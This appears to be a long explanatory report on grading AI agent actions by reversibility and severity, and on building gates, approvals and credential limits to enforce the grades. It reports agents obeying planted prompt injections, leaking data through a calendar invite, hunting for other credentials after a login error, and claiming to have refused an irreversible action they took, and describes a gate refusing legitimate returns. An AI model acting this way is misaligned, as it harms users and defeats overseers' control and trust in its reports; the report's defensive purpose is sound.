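The scorer checks privilege first, then scope, then reversibility, and stops at the first that applies. Reversibility therefore matters only for actions that affect only the user. Changing a shared calendar scores higher than permanently deleting a private file, even if anyone could undo the calendar change in seconds.

A session gets the score of its worst action, or L6 if it contains two or more harmful actions, each more severe than the last. The paper's own example doesn't fit this rule, because the agent sends data to an attacker (L4) and then deletes the sent email (L3). Three AI models that scored the same sessions from the written levels put every such sequence at L4. Owiredu-Ashley treats this as a blind spot in the models, but L4 is the correct score under the published rule. Hiding a theft probably makes it worse, so the rule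 should include that explicitly.

### Five criteria for security work

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), written for teams that use AI to write, defend and test software, sets the highest level of autonomy an action may have. At L4 the agent acts alone. At L3 it acts alone within limits set in advance by a person, and a person can veto its actions and audits a sample of them. At L2 a person approves each action, at L1 the agent only proposes actions, and at L0 a person does the work. The labels run in the opposite direction to Owiredu-Ashley's, where L4 can mean a leak to an outsider.

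Five properties determine the level:

- **consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong;
- **reversibility:** whether and how quickly someone can undo it;
- **time-criticality:** whether the decision must come faster than a competent person can review it;
- **verifiability:** whether something independent of the agent can check the result;
- **adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence what the agent works from, or whether the action changes the models and checks themselves.

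L4 requires a fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low exposure. An action may have L3 if it meets all but one of these conditions, or if it can't wait for review but is quickly reversible or independently checkable. L2 is for actions with high consequence or poor reversibility when there is time to review them. An action drops to L1 if the independent check is weak and either the consequence or the exposure is high. People always make some decisions, including whether to change the requirements, widen the agent's limits, retrain a model or disable a control.

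These rules can put the same action in two levels. For example, a harmless, easily checked reminder that can't be unsent qualifies for L3 because it fails only the reversibility condition, but its poor reversibility also puts it in L2. An operator has to decide which rule takes priority, and the lower level is the safer choice.

The verifiability criterion is the most original part of the scheme, because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent adds little. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

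ρ = share of all outputs that are wrong and pass the check ÷ (agent's error rate × checker's miss rate on errors from other sources)

Suppose 10% of the clinic agent's letters contain an error, and a checker misses 20% of errors planted by someone else. If the two fail independently, 2% of letters will be wrong and still pass the check. If the actual figure is 6%, ρ is 3, and the checker is much less useful than its test score suggested. A second copy of the same model may well have this problem, but a rule-based check for drug interactions is less likely to have it.

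This is also the only one of the four schemes that accounts for urgency, which was a large part of the case for naloxone standing orders. But the agent may not take an action outside the agreed limits without approval, even if the action can't wait.

### The clinic's six actions

The table applies the four sets of rules to the clinic. Owiredu-Ashley's column gives the level for an action caused by an attacker, since everything the user legitimately requests is L0.

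| Action | Waghmare and Sufi: reversibility | Hsu and colleagues: type | Owiredu-Ashley: harm in an attack | Ghanem: most autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read a chart** | R0 | A1 | L0 | L4 |
| **Draft a letter** | R1 | A3 | L2 | L3 |
| **Book a visit** | R2 | A5, or A7 because of the text | L4 | L3 |
| **Message a patient** | R4 | A7 | L4 | L2, or L1 for medical advice |
| **Renew a drug** | R4 | No class; A7 is closest | L4 | L2 with an independent check, otherwise L1 |
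| **Delete a record** | R3 | No class; A5 or A6 is closest | L4 | L2 with an independent check, otherwise L1 |

The least convincing row is the one for reading a chart, which all four schemes put at their safest grade. A receptionist who opens a neighbour's chart out of curiosity breaches the neighbour's privacy without changing anything in the chart. Hsu and colleagues partly cover this by recording the sensitivity of an agent's data separately from its action classes. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send information out as R4 unless every recipient is on an approved list.

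Drafting a letter is nearly harmless on the first three scales, because the agent can delete the draft before anyone else sees it. But Ghanem's rules still don't allow full autonomy, because no independent check can show that a letter to a specialist is right.

The schemes differ most on booking. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change that incidentally sends a notification by how recoverable the change is. Cancelling the visit frees the slot with little loss, so the booking is R2. In the bank scheme, the calendar entry is an internal write and the text message is an external communication. Owiredu-Ashley's scale puts the booking at L4 because it reaches the patient. Ghanem's puts it at L3 because a booking is easy to cancel and check, but outsiders can write the requests the agent reads.

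One of Owiredu-Ashley's experiments shows why a booking can be dangerous, even though L4 seems excessive for an ordinary appointment. Owiredu-Ashley removed an agent's tool for sending email and then attacked the agent 55 times. In one run, the agent achieved the attacker's goal by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark counted this as a successful defence because it checked only for an email. A clinic that blocks its agent from sending messages but lets it make bookings could have the same gap.

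The schemes differ on whether correcting a message counts as undoing it. Hsu and colleagues call external communication hard to reverse, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible. Under Ghanem's rules, a person can approve a routine message, but if there is no independent way to check medical advice, an agent may do no more than propose it.

The prescription renewal is R4 because the patient may take the tablets before anyone notices a mistake. An appointment reminder is also R4, so this scale can't distinguish a reminder from a prescription for an unsuitable anticoagulant. Owiredu-Ashley's scale can't either, but Ghanem's can because it includes consequence. The bank scheme has no class for prescribing, and according to the paper that proposes it, experts in other fields would have to adapt the details.

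The bank scheme's lack of a class for deletion is a more serious omission, since banks also delete records. A bank that permits A5 so that an agent can write case notes might unintentionally let it erase them. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion is R3 because the clinic has a backup. Without a backup it would be R4, and if the agent had saved a copy it could write back, it could be R1. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, deleting a private file is L3, but a chart is shared data, so this deletion is L4. On Ghanem's scale, it is L2 because a missing record could do harm and there is usually time to ask.

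### Why deleting a message doesn't undo it

If the clinic sends a test result to the wrong patient, it may be able to delete the message from the patient's inbox, but the patient may already have read it. The patient may also have told others, and the clinic can't find out whom. *Reversibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives gossip as an example of something easy to spread and harder to take back.

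This is why Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. *POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1 and likewise gives any external side effect a 0.

The exception for incidental notifications is harder to defend. If the clinic treats addiction, an automatic text confirming a visit could reveal the patient's condition to anyone who sees the phone. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance. A sensible test is whether the notification would do harm if the wrong person read it.

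Some messages, such as "your visit is at three", cannot be unsent but are harmless enough to send without approval, so severity needs to be rated separately from reversibility.

### Granting access and delegating

An administrator can often revoke a permission in seconds, but this only prevents further use. Revocation doesn't undo anything the recipient has already done with the permission, such as copying the charts or creating another account.

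Approving access is also a different kind of decision from approving a message, which a person can read first. Someone who approves a new agent has to consider everything it might do. If the clinic's agent is not allowed to delete records but can create a helper that is, the ban does not protect the records.

Three of the four schemes treat actions that expand an agent's authority as a special case. Hsu and colleagues put access and delegation in their top two classes, Owiredu-Ashley gives expanded privilege its own level, and Ghanem lets only people widen an agent's limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise has a top level of autonomy for agents that can delegate, above the level for agents that can only act by themselves.

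Waghmare and Sufi instead put access changes in R3, together with repairs that need a person's help, and acknowledge that the class combines two different ideas. An approver who sees only "R3" can't tell whether the agent wants to delete a file that IT can restore or give a stranger a password. A separate class for access changes would make that clear. Its tier should be at least as strict as that of the worst action the recipient could take with the access.

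### One combined scale or two separate ones

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) rates stakes and reversibility separately, then combines them into four tiers. The agent acts alone in T1, notifies the user in T2 and asks first in T3. T4 actions are off limits unless several parties authorise them. In the healthcare examples, scheduling an appointment is T2, adjusting a medication record is T3 and issuing a clinical decision is T4.

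The scheme is weakened by its rule for combining the two ratings, which puts an action in T4 if it is catastrophic *or* irreversible. Bahidika describes sending an email as intrinsically irreversible, so a literal reading would ban every email, although the examples put non-critical ones in T2. A grid that assigns a tier to each pair of ratings would avoid this by allowing a lenient tier for irreversible actions with trivial stakes. Bahidika tried the tiers on 177 recorded AI incidents, but that exercise combined severity with the system's autonomy, so it provides little evidence about combining stakes with reversibility.

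The EU AI Act makes severity override reversibility in one setting. *Article 7*, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest, lets the European Commission add uses to a list of high-risk AI systems, based partly on how easily someone can reverse the outcome. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct or reverse. A company therefore can't use a refund or a backup to excuse an injury. Applied to individual actions, though, this rule would treat an acne cream that irritates the skin and a fatal bleed alike, unless another rating separated them.

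An operator should probably record both ratings, even if its gate uses only the resulting tier. Adding a backup, for example, makes a deletion easier to reverse, but the missing record does just as much harm until it is restored, so only the reversibility rating should change.

### How many tiers are useful

Given an action's grade, a gate can only allow the action, allow it and notify someone, ask, or refuse. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks about everything from R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the existing permissions, so five classes produce two responses. Most tools also fall at the ends of the scale. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels put 62% of 536 tools in R0 and 21% in R4, which leaves about 16% for the three classes in between.

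*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those that can't be remedied. Once an agent has taken an action in either of the last two classes, a better model or prompt can't remove the cost of reversing course. Developers can reduce it only by changing the tools or the sequence of steps, for example by adding a way to cancel a purchase or by leaving irreversible steps until last. Distinguishing the middle classes helps developers see which actions to fix, which an "ask first" label alone would not do.

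*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers: reversible changes that stay with the user; deletions and anything that leaves the user; and actions involving money or credentials. In its tests of 16 models, agents followed planted instructions from someone without authority in 46% of runs when the change was reversible and 45% when money or credentials were at stake. Even this simple scale captures a difference in risk that the agents ignored, which is a good reason to build it into a gate.

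At the other extreme, *POLAR* gives each action a continuous score. A compensable step's score is its assigned weight multiplied by one minus the expected loss, so a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3 give 0.63. These scores can rank two imperfect remedies, but a gate still needs a cut-off, and the scores' accuracy depends on how well someone chose the weights.

Three or four rules are probably enough for most operators, with more detailed labels underneath to explain why each action got its rule. The twelve bank classes are useful as such labels because they help a bank list what each agent may touch.

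### Mixed effects and unknown actions

A single call can have several effects. Waghmare and Sufi classify the call by its worst effect in scope, and US government computer security has used the same approach for two decades. NIST (2006), the US standards institute, describes a 2004 standard under which agencies rate each system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high impact. The highest of the three becomes the overall rating, as Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* explains. An average would be worse, because two harmless effects could lower the rating of a call that also has a dangerous one.

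The worst-effect rule can be too strict for versatile tools. If one database tool both reads and deletes, every read gets the grade for deletion unless the operator writes separate rules for the two. The rule can also be too lenient, because it doesn't add up small effects. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and describes an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends out 25 small pieces of data, with every step in a low tier. Bahidika proposes counting sensitive reads and outgoing actions across a session and raising the next action's tier when the total passes a limit. Bahidika hasn't tested this, but even a simple count would let a clinic treat the five-thousandth message of the day differently from the first.

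New tools need a grade before anyone has examined them. Waghmare and Sufi grade unrecognised calls R4 unless the tool has annotations from a trusted supplier. With trusted annotations, read-only tools get R0, and other tools that reach outside systems get R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones get R3 and the others get R1. No combination gives R2, because the annotations contain no information about compensation. According to Model Context Protocol, many suppliers provide no annotations, and client software varies in how strictly it applies the cautious defaults.

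Starting a tool in the strictest class is safe, but a harmless tool may stay there because nobody reviews it. Hsu and colleagues give a separate status, U for "unprofiled", to a whole agent deployment whose limits nobody has specified. The bank must then fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept the risk. A clinic could do the same for individual tools by marking a new fax tool as unclassified, blocking it for now, and naming someone to grade it by the end of the week.

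## Can an action's tier be known before it runs?

A gate must assign a tier before a call runs, using the tool's label, the call's arguments and the information available about the session so far. These are usually enough to distinguish reading a file from publishing a post. They are much less reliable for actions that are reversible only under certain conditions, because the gate often can't check whether those conditions hold.

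### Two sets of labels for the same tools

Waghmare and Sufi keep a registry that gives each of 536 tools a class, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. They compared these classes with the tools' own annotations, after converting the annotations to the same scale by a fixed rule. Among the 481 tools with comparable annotations, the two labels differed for 118, or about a quarter. The annotation was stricter in 85 of these cases and more lenient in 33.

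Only some of the differences would change what a gate does. If the gate requires human approval for everything from R2 upwards, the choice of label changes whether 61 tools need approval. Of these, 41 would need it only under the annotations and 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 are annotated as read-only but classed as irreversible in the registry, and an operator should check those ten first.

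The comparison can't show which label is right, because the registry is a draft that its makers wrote with AI assistance. To check the registry, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, rated 148 and set two aside for lack of evidence. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (51%), were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six.

This is weak evidence about the registry's accuracy. Sufi is a coauthor and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI called a browser search tool harmless because it missed an option that writes to a file. Nobody else rated the tools, so we don't know whether two careful people would agree.

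The 51% also understates the match for the whole registry, because the sample overrepresented the rare middle classes. Sufi confirmed 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in the classes between them. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives a match of about 74%.

The result for R1, the restorable class, is the most worrying, because an agent may take R1 actions on its own and report them afterwards. Sufi agreed with the registry on just one of the 31 tools it had put in R1, and moved the other 30 to classes where the gate would require approval first. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, neither of which is clear from a tool's name.

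A registry also counts each tool once, however often agents use it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude rate about a million tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, whereas 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in R4. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where much of the work is easy to restore. Anthropic also couldn't check the ratings by hand because of privacy rules. Even so, irreversible calls are probably much rarer than irreversible tools.

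### Testing whether an undo works

A more direct way to check a label is to carry out the action and then try to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi did this with text files, code, a small database and drafts in web browsers.

In the file experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers undid the agent's edit. Every time, restoring a saved copy brought back the original file and erased the second writer's work. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. If both writers had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

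The database gave a similar result. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers then deleted the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the new row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

The standard way to undo a commit, a saved version of code in Git, is to move the project back by one version. This worked for an ordinary commit but lost the record of a pending merge, so Git would treat the next commit as an ordinary one. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit instead of the agent's.

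Whether a closed browser tab could be recovered depended on the browser and the editor in the page. The table shows what came back when the researchers reopened one.

| Where the draft was | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain text box that saves nothing** | Whole draft | Nothing |
| **Text box that saves every change** | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| **Text box that saved only the first edit** | Whole draft | First edit only |
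| **Rich-text editor that saves nothing** | Nothing | Nothing |

The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, no single class fits every case of closing a browser. The registry puts it in R3, and Sufi's review moved it to R4, but R1 could fit if the page saves every change.

All these tests used small local examples that the researchers chose for testing particular claims. The tests can show that an undo fails under some condition, but not how often undo fails in ordinary work.

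### What a real undo requires

An undo command is therefore not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions still apply: a complete saved copy, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen the change or acted on it. In the file tests where no copy was available, the edit went back to R4 and didn't run. The experiments point to two further conditions:

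- **A tested route:** someone has tried the recovery under the conditions in which the agent works, including awkward ones such as a pending merge.
- **Protection of later work:** the recovery keeps changes that other people have made since, or stops and asks.

An agent that does a task well may still handle a fault badly, which makes the need for a tested route easy to underestimate. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a service carries out a change but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The main test used two small open models on twelve tasks. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, but when the confirmation went missing in tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53% of trials, which could mean charging a customer twice.

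The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. In the three tasks where the service supported these keys, agents that used them always recovered and never duplicated anything. In five other tasks, the service had no protection and every retry repeated the action. The risk of a payment call therefore depends partly on whether the payment service recognises duplicates, which an operator can find out in advance.

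Developers who care only about benchmark scores have little incentive to build such routes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that several standard benchmarks count a payment or a deletion as correct if it completes the task, without checking whether the agent kept a way to reverse it.

An available undo can also make an agent less careful. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling the reservation for a named customer when two reservations matched the name. In one test, they told 13 older agents that the action was reversible and supplied a tool for restoring the record. Agents that had previously held back became more likely to act. But 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs, so users may not know when an undo is needed.

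### Four refunds of $480

Some actions are harmless once but harmful when repeated. Suppose a shop lets its agent give refunds of up to $500 without approval, and the agent gives one customer four refunds of $480 in an afternoon. Each is under the limit, but together they come to $1,920.

A cumulative limit would catch this. If the shop also allows at most $1,000 per customer per day, the first two refunds go through and bring the total to $960. The third would raise it to $1,440, so the gate requires approval. The third call may be identical to the first, so the gate can't determine its tier from the tool and arguments alone. It also needs a record of earlier calls.

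The shop must also decide whether to limit total refunds per customer, for the agent, or both. A fraudster with four accounts can get around a customer limit. An agent limit would prevent that, but it may also interrupt the agent on a busy day of genuine complaints. Using both is probably best, and if several agents can give refunds, all their refunds need to count toward the same totals. The gate should also reserve the money before each refund runs. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together after the first refund could both be approved against the same remaining $520.

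Harm can also come from combining different actions. Willison (2025) describes a proposal by Tim Kellogg in which developers mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to instructions from untrusted sources, and blue if it can do something critical. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. This rule is easy to check because each tool's colour is fixed and the gate only has to record which colours the session has used. But the rule is too strict for many jobs. For example, a customer-service agent has to read emails from strangers (red) and may have to give refunds (blue).

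### A replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule with memory, their software's check on outgoing calls once a session has read data. They compared it with a simple rule that requires approval before any action that changes data. The test used 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks, and 949 of those runs contained an attacker's planted instructions.

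The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link it to a particular action. The rule with memory would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. Over the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simple rule.

The whole gain depended on how the researchers classified reading from the web. An agent can leak stolen data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches, so the rule with memory treated fetching a page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted it as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18 of 29. An earlier version that put every web visit in R4 also caught all 29, with only seven more requests in harmless runs, so the memory may have added little beyond stricter treatment of the web.

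All eleven additional attacks that the rule caught were in a simulated Slack workspace, and requests in harmless runs rose only there. They went from 34 to 47, an increase of 38%. The net increase across all settings was nine because requests fell by four in simulated office work and didn't change in the other settings, most of which were customer service. An operator whose agent works in a chat system should expect an increase closer to the one in Slack.

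Both rules would lead to frequent requests. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the rule with memory, and 118 under the simple one. Saving private files first, so that adding text to them counted as restorable, removed only one request from the harmless runs. Because the runs were recordings, they can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether the person asked would have noticed the attack.

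### Searching for a way back before acting

Instead of giving each tool a fixed class, *POLAR* looks for a way to reverse a call before it runs. Someone first writes down, for every tool that changes data, which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what cost. When the agent proposes a change, the software checks the current data and tries to build a sequence of steps that would undo it. The sequence's score is that of its weakest step:

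score of the sequence = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

If one step scores 0.99 and another 0.63, the sequence scores 0.63. In the tests, the gate blocked any change that scored below 0.80 or had no complete recovery path. The gate didn't try the recovery, so a high score is only a prediction that it would work.

The researchers ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, which made 18 combinations. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. But the shop score of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate had often refused returns and exchanges because of their outside effects, although customers have good reasons to ask for both.

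It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. In another airline test, the researchers removed the information about reversing actions, so the gate refused almost every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perhaps the weaker agents made so many bad changes that refusing most of them was an improvement. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm the gate prevented.

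### How well models foresee consequences

Another option is to have an AI model judge each proposed action in context. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites. People had labelled each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Leading models of the time chose the right label less than 60% of the time. A small model trained on this data reached 80% but still missed about a quarter of the high-risk actions. A common mistake was to rate a "Checkout" button as high-risk even where clicking it didn't place an order, apparently because the models relied on the word on the button.

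Context is especially hard to judge when the danger is in something the task doesn't mention. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested four AI guardrails on 324 actions, and the best was right 79.9% of the time. The study then altered some of the computer environments to add a hidden trap. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other sites. Deleting the whole history completes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep. No guardrail was right more than 57% of the time on actions from the altered environments.

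The best guardrail also helped little when it supervised an agent through whole tasks. The agent completed 17 of 45 tasks unsafely without the guardrail and 15 with it. The number completed safely stayed at 28, because the guardrail made one more task end safely but wrongly stopped another.

Newer models are much more careful than older ones when a search result shows that something is missing. In the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues, the search sometimes showed one reservation but reported that two matched. The 36 older agents went ahead in 54% of these runs. The newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second reservation and never went ahead. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, the newest models went ahead in 93 to 100% of runs.

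Better reasoning can't solve this second problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it must act equally often in both until it asks a question. The remedy is a better search tool. When the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the tool also checked the customer's street, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer.

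Models also make mistakes about what their own actions will do. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model working at a command line correctly predicted the next result 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after special training. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that trusts an optimistic prediction may act when the conditions for the action don't hold. The paper recommends checking with the real environment or a stronger model before acting.

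Judging a finished session seems to be easier. When three models graded 188 recorded sessions on Owiredu-Ashley's severity scale, they matched a rule-based score in 86 to 97% of cases, although half of the sessions were harmless. Such grading is useful for audits but comes too late to block an action. An audit also can't safely rely on the agent's own account, because *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

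### Fixed labels or judgement in context

*Revisable by Design* treats a task's reversibility as a property of its tools, which an operator can know before work begins. This supports the use of fixed labels, which someone can inspect and test once, and an attacker's text can't change the result of a fixed rule. But the recovery experiments show that a label can't settle everything in advance. For example, deleting a new table is a safe undo only until somebody else adds a row to it, because deleting the table would then delete their data too.

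Fixed warnings may also help the agent itself. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built puzzles in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once, but can't change any fact it has read. Reading the wrong record therefore makes the puzzle harder or impossible to solve. Four of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. For three of the four, one reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. The setting is artificial, but the result suggests that a warning attached to each action works better than a general instruction. The puzzles also show that reading isn't always harmless. For example, an agent that opens a one-time download link may use it up.

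The argument for judging each call in context is that fixed labels are too strict for some calls and too lenient for others. They delay a shop's ordinary returns, and they can fail to distinguish clearing one site's history from clearing all of it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers plan to consider whether software should work out some annotations while the agent is running.

*AIRGuard* (2026) combines the two approaches. Fixed rules determine what the agent is authorized to do, and a model then estimates the risk of each sensitive action in context. If the estimate is high or uncertain, the action can be inspected more closely, referred to the user or blocked. Even a low estimate can't permit an action that the rules don't cover.

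Letting the model tighten a fixed rule but not loosen it is a sensible default while models misjudge so many actions. If the model is too cautious, it causes a delay or asks an unnecessary question, and if it misses a danger, the fixed rule still applies. But the model can't correct a fixed rule that is too strict, so an operator can write narrow exceptions in advance, based on facts that ordinary software can check. For example, a shop could let its agent accept a return without asking a person if the order is less than 30 days old, the money goes back to the original card and the refund fits within the daily limit.

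## How can software hold an agent to its tiers?

A gate can hold an agent to its tiers only if the agent's requests have no effect until the gate releases them. Lemkin's project had no such gate. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists three more safeguards the project lacked: separate credentials for development and production, a person's approval of the exact change, and a record that didn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

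### One refund through the gate

Suppose a shop's agent asks to refund $620 for order 8841, and the shop lets it refund up to $500 without approval. The request goes through seven steps:

1. **Intercept.** The agent has no connection to the payment service. It can only send a request to the gate, which holds the service's key.
2. **Identify.** The gate reads the tool's name and arguments. It also checks that order 8841 exists and that the customer paid at least $620, since a correctly formatted request can still name an order that doesn't exist.
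3. **Apply the deny rules.** The shop never sends a refund to a card other than the original one. A request that broke this rule would end here.
4. **Apply the allow rules.** The refund is over $500, so no allow rule covers it.
5. **Ask or refuse.** The gate shows a manager the order, the amount and the card. If nobody answers, it refuses.
6. **Recheck.** The manager approves ten minutes later. The gate looks at the order again, because a colleague may have refunded it by phone in the meantime.
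7. **Record.** The gate makes the refund and stores the request, the approval and the payment service's reference number.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, also recommend checking deny rules first, then allow rules, and leaving whatever remains to a person. Deny rules have to come first because allow rules are often broad. If the shop first checked a rule allowing all small refunds, a small refund to a stranger's card would go through.

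In outline, the gate's code could look like this:

```
function gate(call, history):
    action = identify(call)            # tool, arguments and target
    tier = tier_of(action)             # REFUSE if the call is unknown
    approval = none

    if tier == REFUSE or matches_deny_rule(action):
        return refuse(action)

    if tier == ASK or not matches_allow_rule(action, history):
        approval = ask_person(action)  # no answer means no
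        if not valid(approval, action):
            return refuse(action)

    if conditions_changed(action):
        return refuse(action)

    save_prior_state(action)
    result = run(action, credential_for(action))
    record(action, approval, result)
    return result
```

The `refuse` function also records the attempt and gives the agent a reason, so it can try something safer. Any error before the action runs, such as a rule file that fails to load, should also end in a refusal.

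This default is easy to get wrong. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restricts which files a command can touch. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), its Linux and Windows versions used to allow access to a file location when they couldn't determine whether the rules permitted it. Since version 0.150.0, they have blocked access in those cases.

A gate should also work out the tier itself. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit, sensibly recommends routing an agent's plan by a machine-readable risk rating instead of a written explanation. Its sample code sends any plan not rated "low" to a person, including a plan with no rating. But the agent rates its own plan, so an agent that repeated the Replit agent's mistake about Drizzle would rate its plan "low" and skip the approval.

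### Mechanisms that support each tier

A gate can't control an action that bypasses it. According to the UT Austin slides, when a program calls an outside service directly, the permission rules for an agent's tools never apply to that call. Several other mechanisms limit the damage in such cases, or make it safer to let an action through the gate.

| Mechanism | Tier it mainly serves | What it adds |
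|---|---|---|
| **Credentials limited to one task** | Stop | The agent has no key to services outside the task |
| **Sandbox** | Go ahead | The agent can work freely where its mistakes stay contained |
| **Prior-state capture** | Go ahead | Someone can restore what the agent changed |
| **Delay with a cancel window** | Go ahead and notify | Someone can stop an action before it takes effect |
| **Spending limit** | Go ahead up to the limit, then ask | The total loss has a ceiling |
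| **Single-use approval** | Ask | A person's approval covers one exact action |

Credentials deserve the most attention because they determine what an agent can do if every other control fails. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the cloud version of Codex makes passwords and keys available during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts. Changing a permission setting is a weaker measure. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing an app's permission doesn't revoke access the user has already granted. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

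Agents sometimes look for other credentials when theirs don't work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got a login error and began searching settings files for others. Telling an agent which credentials to use is therefore not enough, and an operator should also keep the others where the agent can't read them.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits the files and networks a program can reach. It allows a large "go ahead" tier because nobody has to judge each command. Huang and Zhou suggest nesting such limits, from the sandbox out to caps on requests and spending, but acknowledge that tighter limits make the agent less useful. A sandbox also can't check whether permitted work is correct. In the UT Austin slides' example, an operating system can't distinguish a right grade from a wrong one.

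Saving a copy of the prior state before an action makes it possible to undo some of the mistakes an agent can make inside its sandbox. The gate should save the copy where the agent can't change it. If saving everything is impractical, the gate can at least check whether there is anything to lose. For example, when a command could discard unsaved code changes, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lists those changes for the model that reviews the command.

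A cancel window makes an irreversible action reversible for a short time. If the shop holds each outgoing email for ten minutes, nobody outside sees it during that time, and cancelling it fully restores the earlier state. The delay has to come before the email leaves the shop's own system. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* tells users of its agent that the stop button may not work on a running action, and that they should consider an action done once it has reached an outside system.

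A cancel window is useful only if somebody is likely to look during it. Ten minutes in the middle of the night gives no real protection, and any delay is harmful when the action is to lock a stolen account. Because the action goes ahead if nobody responds, a cancel window is unsuitable for the most harmful actions. Claude Code uses the opposite rule for commands that it recognises as deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder. In auto mode, it prompts the user in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody responds.

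Spending limits suit refunds and other compensable actions, where the main question is how much the shop can afford to lose before somebody notices. The gate has to apply the limit to the running total, as the four refunds of $480 showed.

### Approvals that cover one exact action

An approval is much less useful if the agent can change the action afterwards or use the same approval twice. To prevent both, each approval in the UT Austin slides stores a digest of the request, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that the gate accepts only once. The digest is a short code that software calculates from the request's full text, and changing a single character produces a different digest.

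In the refund example, the manager would approve $620 to the original card for order 8841. If the agent then submitted $640, the digests wouldn't match, and the gate would refuse. Submitting the approved refund again would also fail, because the gate would already have used up the random number. The approval also lists conditions that must still be true when the action runs. In the slides' example, the agent can publish a make-up quiz only if no student has attempted it yet.

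This strictness can be inconvenient. Suppose a teacher approves grades for 120 students and then corrects one. If a single digest covers the whole file, the teacher has to approve all 120 again. With a separate digest for each student, only the corrected grade needs a new approval, and the other 119 can go out.

For destructive actions such as deleting data, the slides require either approval from two people or an emergency override with stronger identity checks and a later review. The override resembles the emergency rule for Schedule II drugs, which allows a prescription by phone but requires follow-up.

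### Claude Code's auto mode

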